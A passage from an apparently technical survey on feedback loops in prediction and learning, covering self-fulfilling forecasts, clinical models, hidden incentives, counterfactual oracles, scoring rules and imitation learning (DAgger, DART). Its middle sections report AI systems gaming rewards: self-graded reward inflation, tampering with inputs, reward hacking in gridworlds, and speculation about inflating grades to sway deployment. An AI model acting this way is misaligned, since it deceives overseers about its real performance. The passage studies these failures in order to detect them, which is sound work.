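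Past retraining may already have supplied some of this variation. The first few rounds in the coin example used t = 0, 0.1 and 0.125, and the outcomes under each can help estimate e without a new experiment. This works only if someone recorded which model was in use for each case and nothing else changed in the meantime. A system that has stayed at its stable point for years produces no new variation, like the seller who never changes the price.

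A fitted map can be wrong because there were too few cases (statistical error) or because the wrong kind of map was fitted (misspecification error). More data of the same kind reduce only the statistical error. For instance, if people stopped responding once t passed 0.15, a straight line fitted to trials at 0 and 0.4 would miss this however many cases the forecaster collected at those values. A third trial between the two would reveal the bend. Another safeguard that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe is to choose the model that does best in the worst case over a set of maps close to the fitted one.

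The task is easier when a prediction about a person affects only that person's outcome, not their recorded features or anyone else's outcome. A school's prediction of graduation may work this way if the school has enough staff to help one student without neglecting another. The builder then needs to learn only how the outcome depends on the features and the prediction. But a single fixed model always gives the same prediction for the same features, so the builder cannot use its data to separate the prediction's effect from that of the features without further assumptions.

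Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only where data are easy to obtain, mainly in simulation, because every round needs a fresh sample. That weakens the usual argument that stability is the practical choice. Anyone with a simulator good enough for retraining can also use it to search for the optimum directly, by comparing candidate models on the data each one induces. Retraining makes more sense for something like click prediction, where new outcomes arrive daily. A bank that must wait years to see which borrowers default can complete few rounds of either method, so it has more reason to vary its models deliberately from the start.

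### Forecasts that match the outcomes and are worth little

In the coin example the optimum lowers the risk by only about 1%, but the difference can be far larger. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, revisits the question of whether public forecasts can be accurate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that forecasts can exist that influence events and still match them, but did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

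Perdomo shows that efficient algorithms can produce multicalibrated forecasts even if people's response to the forecast jumps at some threshold. Such forecasts match the outcomes on average, both overall and within many overlapping groups of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, they are also performatively stable relative to a chosen set of rivals, provided the groups include the right comparisons.

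But such a forecast can also be the worst one available. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every forecast is therefore off by 0.01, but a forecaster who randomly announces either 1/2 or a number just above it matches the average outcome and passes every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The squared loss is about 0.25, the same as for predicting a fair coin, because the event happens about half the time. If the forecaster always announced 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the loss would be 0.01.

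Announcing 1 would have given the same loss and made the event almost certain. If the event is a bank run, the choice between 0 and 1 matters enormously, but both forecasts are equally accurate. So when a forecast has this much influence, its designers have to decide which outcome they want and include that preference in the loss. Otherwise they may also give the system an incentive to steer outcomes just to make them predictable.

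### A clinical model that stays accurate and does harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by whether it still predicts well after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The centre then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

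Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treated everyone, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survived. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive but only 20 with fast ones do, so 20 more patients die.

The AUC, a common measure of a model's performance, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rose from 0.60 before deployment to 0.71 afterwards because the policy widened the gap between the groups.

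A calibration check would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the centre retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20%, the policy will stay the same, and the forecasts will match the outcomes. Retraining therefore removes the only warning sign, while the harm continues. The retrained model is performatively stable, and its squared loss is lower than that of an accurate model under the old policy (0.20 against 0.24) because the deaths are easier to predict.

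van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A model that improves care should therefore lose some calibration. Its AUC may also fall, as when doctors give preventive drugs to patients at high risk of a heart attack and fewer of them have one. A hospital that then withdrew the model for poor performance would be ending a successful policy.

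Whether a change in AUC is good or bad depends on who received treatment before and whom the model selects:

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Policy before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
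| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These readings hold only if the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature, the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without proper tests, and don't recommend using it to approve new ones.

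The same loop can preserve an outdated prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO (treatment with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body) to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model might put recipients of stem-cell transplants in this group. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's data would not show the improvement, because none of these patients would receive ECMO.

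*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This leaves less usable data. It can also mislead, because doctors may have treated those patients after noticing hopeful signs that the records omit.

A better approach is to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, which requires data from randomised trials or records that include the reasons for past treatment decisions. In the cancer example, such a model would have shown that radiotherapy doubled survival for patients with fast tumours.

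Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to test whether using a model helps patients. The trial gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers work without it. At the cancer centre, such a trial would have found 40% survival among patients whose doctors used the model and 50% among the rest, regardless of any change in the AUC.

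## Checking whether a system gains by altering its own inputs

The cancer centre's model raised its own measured accuracy by changing who received treatment, but its training did not reward this, because the centre fitted it to old records that its predictions could not affect. A company that tunes a recommendation system on live clicks does reward such changes, because it keeps whichever settings score best, including any that do so by making the audience more predictable.

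Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a learner's score. They call the incentive revealed if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away users with unpredictable tastes. If its training is based only on the current click, that incentive stays hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it even though the score stays the same.

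### A test that a short-sighted learner should pass

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. One is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
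|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore like changing an audience, because the learner gives up some reward now for better inputs later. The learners in the test are myopic, meaning their training counts only the current reward. A myopic learner should defect, so one that mostly cooperates fails the test, even though it earns more in the long run.

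The other test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other doesn't vary in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number and removes an expected squared error of 1 on the second.

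Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed under population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has defected for several rounds gets −1/2 in the round that decides the ranking, while one that has cooperated gets 0, so copying spreads cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent copying led to more failures.

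Failures occurred even when the method copied policies after every round, which seems to leave no room for long-term rewards. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the method copies its policy to another learner. But each defector earns 1/2 only once. After that it earns −1/2, less than the cooperators, so the method soon overwrites it.

Q-learning can fail for a similar reason without any copying. In the version tested, the learner keeps an average reward for each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and acts at random 10% of the time. A run of defections mostly adds rewards of −1/2 to one average, and a run of cooperation mostly adds zeros to the other. The averages stay close together, although defecting would have given 1/2 more reward in any given round. The learner conditions on its action when it should treat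 the action as an intervention.

Q-learning ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had started those runs with an invented memory of a loss from defecting and a first state in which the learner had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, it learned to defect in every run. The result shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Longer runs of 50,000 steps suggest that it can last.

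### Swapping environments, and a simulated news site

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it and gains nothing itself. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most settings, and no Q-learning run ended with mostly cooperation. With only ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still reached 20% at times.

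A simulation of a news site gave a less encouraging result. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network predicted which type each visitor would click. The more the top article interested users, the more likely they were to return, and seeing an article increased their interest in similar ones. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the audience.

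Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests more. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and caused less below that. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable here because the audiences drifted apart, so a learner moved between audiences for which different predictions were best.

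The simulated users changed because the researchers had programmed them to, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. But it does show that one training method can change users more than another, even when the audience and the score are the same.

### Agents that can rewrite their own observations

A recommender can alter its inputs only through its users. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can alter its inputs directly. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. Ring and Orseau ask which idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

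A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report a constant 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects if the box is real but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

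P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The threshold is 2/3 when r = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r = 0.9. An agent that earns good rewards honestly needs to be surer of the box, but enough evidence will persuade it too.

A goal-seeking agent that judges success by its observations also uses the box, because it can make the box display the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box produce something easy to predict. Both replace what the world sends them, which is an extreme self-blinding loop. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only its reward and keep observing the world. If the world can also damage its code, it may act as if its only aim were to survive, since it must stay intact to keep receiving the false reward.

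An agent that values knowledge, by contrast, gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It can learn little from the output of a program it wrote itself and does better to observe the world, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently. They argue for these conclusions informally. A designer could not simply adopt this agent, because it has no reason to do a task that teaches it nothing.

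### What trained systems have done

A language model that grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward has something close to a delusion box. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

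When Llama was trained to write one-sentence news summaries with its own grades as the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. When it was trained on the outside measure instead, quality was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect, so only about 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward. The rest was overconfidence that was present without that link. Inflation was only about 0.20 when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, which has clear answers. Mistral inflated its grades while still getting 75% of its arithmetic right, so a system can corrupt its score and still do its task.

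Agents may alter their inputs even when solving the task would earn more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), reinforcement-learning agents could refill a signal that indicated their needs were satisfied. The total reward available from this signal had a proven limit, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents nevertheless finished with their needs satisfied and the task unsolved, and they did worse than agents without the signal. A modest penalty for refilling the signal restored the intended behaviour. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out input tampering by calculating that solving the task earns the most reward, because training may settle on an easier policy.

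Larger language models show a related weakness. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds into text. These are small puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Frontier and mid-scale models earned high visible rewards and poor safety scores without any training on the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, because the models were already competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. The puzzles cover several kinds of badly specified reward, so these results do not measure input-altering alone.

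### Forecasts that make themselves easy to get right

A forecaster can also improve its score by making outcomes easier to predict, as in the biased coin example. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises this concern about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the forecast is p, the true probability becomes:

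f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-confirming, because each makes itself exactly right. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The expected squared error shows which forecasts score best:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
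| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run 95% likely. A forecaster that searched for the lowest error would therefore cause a run, even if it had no goal involving banks. A forecast of 3% would have left the bank fairly safe.

Whether training finds that forecast depends on the method. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain that ordinary gradient training takes the outcome as given and moves each forecast towards it. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Both end points are performatively stable, and which one training reaches depends only on the starting point. Methods that try different forecasts and compare the resulting scores, such as policy gradients and Q-learning, can instead find the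 forecast of 100%. A search over training settings can also find it if the search favours whichever version scores best over a whole episode.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to stop an oracle from raising its score by influencing the people who read its answers. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle and so earn it the maximum reward. Their counterfactual oracle is scored only in randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer. In those episodes, an automatic system compares the answer with the eventual outcome. In every other episode, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

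This oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot raise its score by persuading readers. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

A test of the idea used 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecast. If people did read it, a company's profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A model retrained on published results would keep raising its forecast until forecast and profit were both 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to answer 6, the profit the company would earn if nobody read the forecast.

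That answer is correct only if nobody reads it. In this example, the published figure is too low by 30% of the unread profit, and readers have to correct it themselves. The oracle also learns only from unread episodes, so if these are one in a hundred, it gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. Someone also has to find out the truth in those episodes. For example, to learn whether a treatment works, doctors would have to give it even though nobody had read the oracle's advice.

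A second oracle can undo the protection. If an oracle's answer is hidden and people then ask another oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer forecasts a world that the second has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the question again.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, replied that ordinary supervised training already provides much of this protection. If the correct answers used in training come from a process the model cannot influence, such as weather records from before it existed, the model gains nothing by making a self-confirming forecast. The counterfactual design adds continued learning after deployment and picks the scored cases at random so that they resemble the cases people read.

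The protection disappears if a company retrains a model on outcomes that its published forecasts have affected. In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner also objected that a real computer calculates the score and a capable system might tamper with it. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent would not train a model to do so. But a model might still tamper if it has learned to aim for a low recorded error rather than for accuracy, and the two aims produce identical behaviour until there is a chance to tamper. Dai no longer thought he had ruled out tampering, and noted that even a model that aims for accuracy might try to change the correct answer to match its own.

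### How far an honest scoring rule lets a forecaster stray

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error and the logarithmic score both qualify. But the guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

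Oesterheld and colleagues examine what happens without that assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

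A forecaster can gain from a small exaggeration because it reduces accuracy very little. If the forecaster moves a distance d from an honest forecast, the loss of accuracy is proportional to d². The change in the outcome is proportional to d, and so is the gain from making it easier to predict. The gain is therefore larger than the loss when d is small.

They also limit how far the forecaster can stray. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, the limit is:

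|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|

Here L is the most that the true probability can move for each one-point change in the forecast. If L is 0.2, a best-scoring forecast of 90% can be wrong by at most eight points. The best-scoring forecast for the biased coin overstated the probability by five points, which is exactly the largest error possible for that forecast.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but it then penalises the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With L = 0.5 and a permitted error of one point, an exponential rule must penalise a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In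 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead adds audits for yes-or-no questions and constructs simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, where the forecast's effects on those outcomes were chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven would produce about the same error. Real forecasts may influence outcomes much less than the simulated ones did, so this figure is not an estimate of typical errors.

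### Running the checks

An evaluator should first list everything that selects between versions of the system, including gradient updates, searches over settings, live trials and the decision about which version to release. Any step that compares scores after the system has had time to affect its inputs can reward it for altering them. The evaluator can then run the whole selection process on the prisoner's dilemma, because testing the basic learner alone would miss the failures that population-based training caused. The test needs more than one run, because a method that fails a third of the time has a 13% chance of passing all of five runs and a less than 2% chance of passing all of ten.

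For a system already in use, a frozen copy of an early version can help show whether users have become easier to predict. Suppose a recommender's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80% in six months, and the frozen copy now scores 72% on the same users. The copy has not changed, so the users have become easier for it to predict. A comparison group that received random recommendations can show whether the recommender caused this or tastes changed for some other reason.

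This measures the shift but does not show whether training rewarded it. To find out, the evaluator can train two systems that differ only in whether the altered input affects the score, as Africa and Ting did with self-grades. For a forecaster, withholding a random share of forecasts shows how much publishing them changes the outcomes. Retraining from several starting points can show that more than one forecast is self-confirming, as in the bank example.

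A system can pass these tests because it is too weak to exploit an incentive that its training has revealed. In the news simulation, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so evaluators need to repeat the tests on each stronger version. A remedy that works in a simple test may fail elsewhere, as context swapping did. Çağatan and Zhao found that some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task, and a model that understood the task better might behave worse.

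Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward. A test that compares only rewarded and unrewarded grading could miss this, because the model would have a reason to inflate its grades in both conditions.

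## Training a policy on the situations its own mistakes create

A recommender may change its audience because doing so raises its score. An agent that imitates an expert has no such incentive, but its small mistakes can still change what it sees. For example, the builders of the self-steering car that drifts onto the verge used behaviour cloning. They recorded a good driver and trained a model to predict the driver's action from the camera image. The recordings contain few examples of steering back from the verge, so the model's predictions there are unreliable, and a wrong one takes the car further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

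### How small errors add up

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and a cloned policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step while it is in situations that the expert would visit. If it recovers at once from every slip, it takes one wrong step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first slip is also wrong. The probability of having slipped by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps is:

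Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 37

Both policies would score the same on recorded drives, but the difference between them in use grows with the length of the task:

| Error rate and length | Recovers at once | Each slip lasts five steps on average | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 100 steps | 1 | 4.6 | 37 |
| 0.1%, 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.1%, 200 steps | 0.2 | 1.0 | 19 |

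When a task grows from 100 to 200 steps, a policy that recovers from its mistakes takes twice as many wrong steps, but one that doesn't recover takes nearly four times as many.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit on this damage. Let T be the number of steps, ε the policy's error rate in the expert's situations, and J the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then:

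J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 100, which is looser than the 37 in the example. But there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a limit that grows only in proportion to T:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

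Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always get the car back into its lane within five steps, u would be about 5. If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first. The recoverability condition is that u is small. This depends on the task, whereas a low ε has to be achieved through training.

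### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to achieve it. The procedure is:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run a mixture of policy and expert, in which the expert chooses each action with probability β and the policy chooses otherwise.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in every situation visited, including those where the policy acted, and store the answers as labels.
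4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Lower β and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

When the policy drifts onto the verge in step 2, the dataset gains an image of the verge with the label "steer left". As in Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, the policy's own action affects what happens next but never becomes a label.

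The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Letting the expert choose some of the actions for longer prevents poor early policies from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach. But the average β must tend to zero, or the data will keep coming from a mixture of expert and learner that nobody will deploy.

The proof that DAgger works treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, and its loss is that policy's error in the situations the policy reached. As in Farina and Perdomo's proof about performative stability, training on all the data so far has low regret for suitable losses. Suppose one policy would have an error of 1% on the pooled data, and average regret has fallen to 0.2 percentage points. The policies from all the rounds then have an average error of at most 1.2%, each measured in the situations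 it created, so at least one of them has an error of 1.2% or less.

The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. The guarantee is also limited by how well the best policy can do on the pooled data. If the model is too simple to handle both normal driving and recovery, its error will stay high however many rounds the builder runs.

One test used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. With plain cloning, more laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly alike and the policy learned little from them about recovering. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

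In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its recordings did not show what to do right beside an obstacle. Under DAgger, the player got stuck in early rounds, the expert labeled those situations with the action it would take, and the player learned to get free. Halving the expert's share of control each round gave a slightly higher average distance than removing the expert after the first round (3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Reducing the share by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

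In some tasks, errors compound even with expert labels. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a worst case in which the learner cannot undo a mistake. With 50 states and 5,000 demonstrations, the learner has up to about a 1% chance at each step of meeting a state for which it has no example. The chance that it has already gone wrong grows with every step, so the total loss grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the expert during training.

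### Other ways to get examples of recovery

Labeling data for DAgger is hard for a human expert. A driver who labels the car's situations has to quickly turn a wheel that is not steering the car. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add in *DART* that a half-trained robot may enter dangerous states, and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computing.

One remedy is to let the expert take over, as in HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger). The expert watches the policy run, takes control when it goes wrong and demonstrates the recovery. This feels more natural to the expert, because their actions have their usual effects, and it can prevent a crash. But the examples start only when the expert steps in, so a late takeover shows how to get back from the edge of the road but not how to avoid drifting towards it.

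DART instead adds noise to the demonstrations. While the expert drives, the system slightly disturbs the steering, and the expert's corrections provide examples of recovery close to the normal path. To choose the noise for the next round, the builder trains a policy on the first demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's. If the policy misjudges steering more than speed, for example, most of the noise goes into steering. The builder also scales the total noise to match a guess at how large the final policy's error will be.

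On a simulated humanoid, the noise DART adds to the expert's actions reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during training, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. DART was also up to three times faster to compute. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62% better than behavior cloning on average. Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their analysis also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of human experts.

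A simulator can show which situations the learner reaches without endangering anything or taking more of the expert's time. Knowing how the world responds to actions also helps the learner plan a way back to familiar situations. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with this knowledge, the worst-case loss can be kept to growing with the task's length to the power 1.5 instead of 2. For a 100-step task, this makes the loss ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

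Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, combine a simulator with stored demonstrations. One version of their method, ALICE, gives more weight to demonstrations from situations that the learner visits more often than the expert. If the verge makes up 5% of the learner's situations and 0.5% of the expert's, each record from the verge counts ten times. As with the Horvitz-Thompson weights for rarely patrolled regions, this does nothing for a situation with no records at all. They therefore divide imitation problems into three regimes:

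| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the learner's situations? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Cloning with plenty of data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Stored demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | An expert who can label new situations |

In the Goldilocks regime, the limit for plain cloning is TCuε, where C is the largest ratio of the learner's rate of visiting a situation to the expert's. With T = 100 steps, an error rate ε of 1%, u = 1 and C = 10, the limit is 10 wrong steps, and perfect reweighting lowers it to 1.

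Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they could not show ALICE's advantage on the usual benchmarks. Plain cloning from 25 demonstrations already performed within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of the seven control tasks they tried, so ALICE had almost no room to improve on it.

### Policies that copy their own last action

Giving a policy more information can make drift worse. Suppose a driver's recordings have ten frames a second, and the driver switches between accelerating and braking once every ten seconds. A model given the previous action can predict 99% of the driver's actions by repeating that action. But a car that follows this rule never switches, so once it brakes, it keeps braking.

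Spencer and colleagues describe this problem in a car approaching a yellow light, and cite similar observations from self-driving research going back to 2006. The sign is that adding past actions to the policy's inputs makes it predict recordings better but drive worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In 2019 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called the problem causal confusion, because the model wrongly treats the previous action as a cause of the next one. They proposed experiments to find the true causes. Spencer and colleagues reply that in those test problems the learner could observe everything that affected the expert's choice, so there was no hidden cause to find. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cloning would recover the right rule. They attribute the problem to limited data or too simple a model, which leaves the remaining errors concentrated in the few moments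 when the action should change.

Both sides agree that more recordings do not help if the expert knows something the learner cannot see, as with the prize and the frog. A builder therefore needs to know whether the expert had information that is missing from the recordings.

### The case for plain cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning need not do so badly on long tasks. Their learner minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, summed over all steps. This loss is also common in training language models.

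To compare whole runs instead of single steps, suppose that the learner and a deterministic expert start in the same situation and meet the same chance events. They stay in identical situations until they first choose different actions. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. If a run's total reward is between 0 and R, a disagreement can reduce it by at most R, so the learner's expected reward is lower than the expert's by at most R times that chance.

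If the same parameters govern every step, a longer demonstration contains more evidence about them, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues prove that the limit on the chance of a disagreement then depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policies considered, but not on the number of steps. For a fixed error rate, the arithmetic is unchanged. At 1% per step, the chance of a disagreement in 100 steps is still 63%, and a policy that never recovers still takes 37 wrong steps on average.

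On a task ten times as long, a policy that never recovers from an error therefore needs a tenth of the error rate per step to be wrong in the same share of steps. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, it is wrong in 37% of them, as before. With an error rate of 1%, it would be wrong in 90%.

The result has several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent. If some error is unavoidable, the penalty for long tasks can return.
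- The steps must share parameters. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case allows a separate rule for every step, so the two results are compatible.
- The expert must be deterministic. If it chooses at random between actions and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. It grows only linearly if no single action changes the later reward by much.

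When the conditions hold, no method that queries the expert can improve on log-loss cloning for every class of policies, but querying can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

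Their experiments match the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, once they scaled the rewards so that length alone did not raise the total. They gave the learner the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow, because longer sequences required a more complex policy. The kart learner was not guaranteed to be able to represent the person's steering policy, because it used a linear rule applied to a small image. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

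To decide between more cloning and a method such as DAgger, a builder can measure the policy's error both on new recordings of the expert and on a sample of the policy's own runs that the expert has labelled. Laskey and colleagues define the loss from drift as the difference between the two. If the errors are 1% and 8%, most of the error on the policy's own runs comes from drift, and more recordings of the same kind may help little. If they are 5% and 5.5%, the policy copies the expert poorly even in familiar situations, and the builder should first improve the model or collect more demonstrations.

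### DAgger for language-model agents

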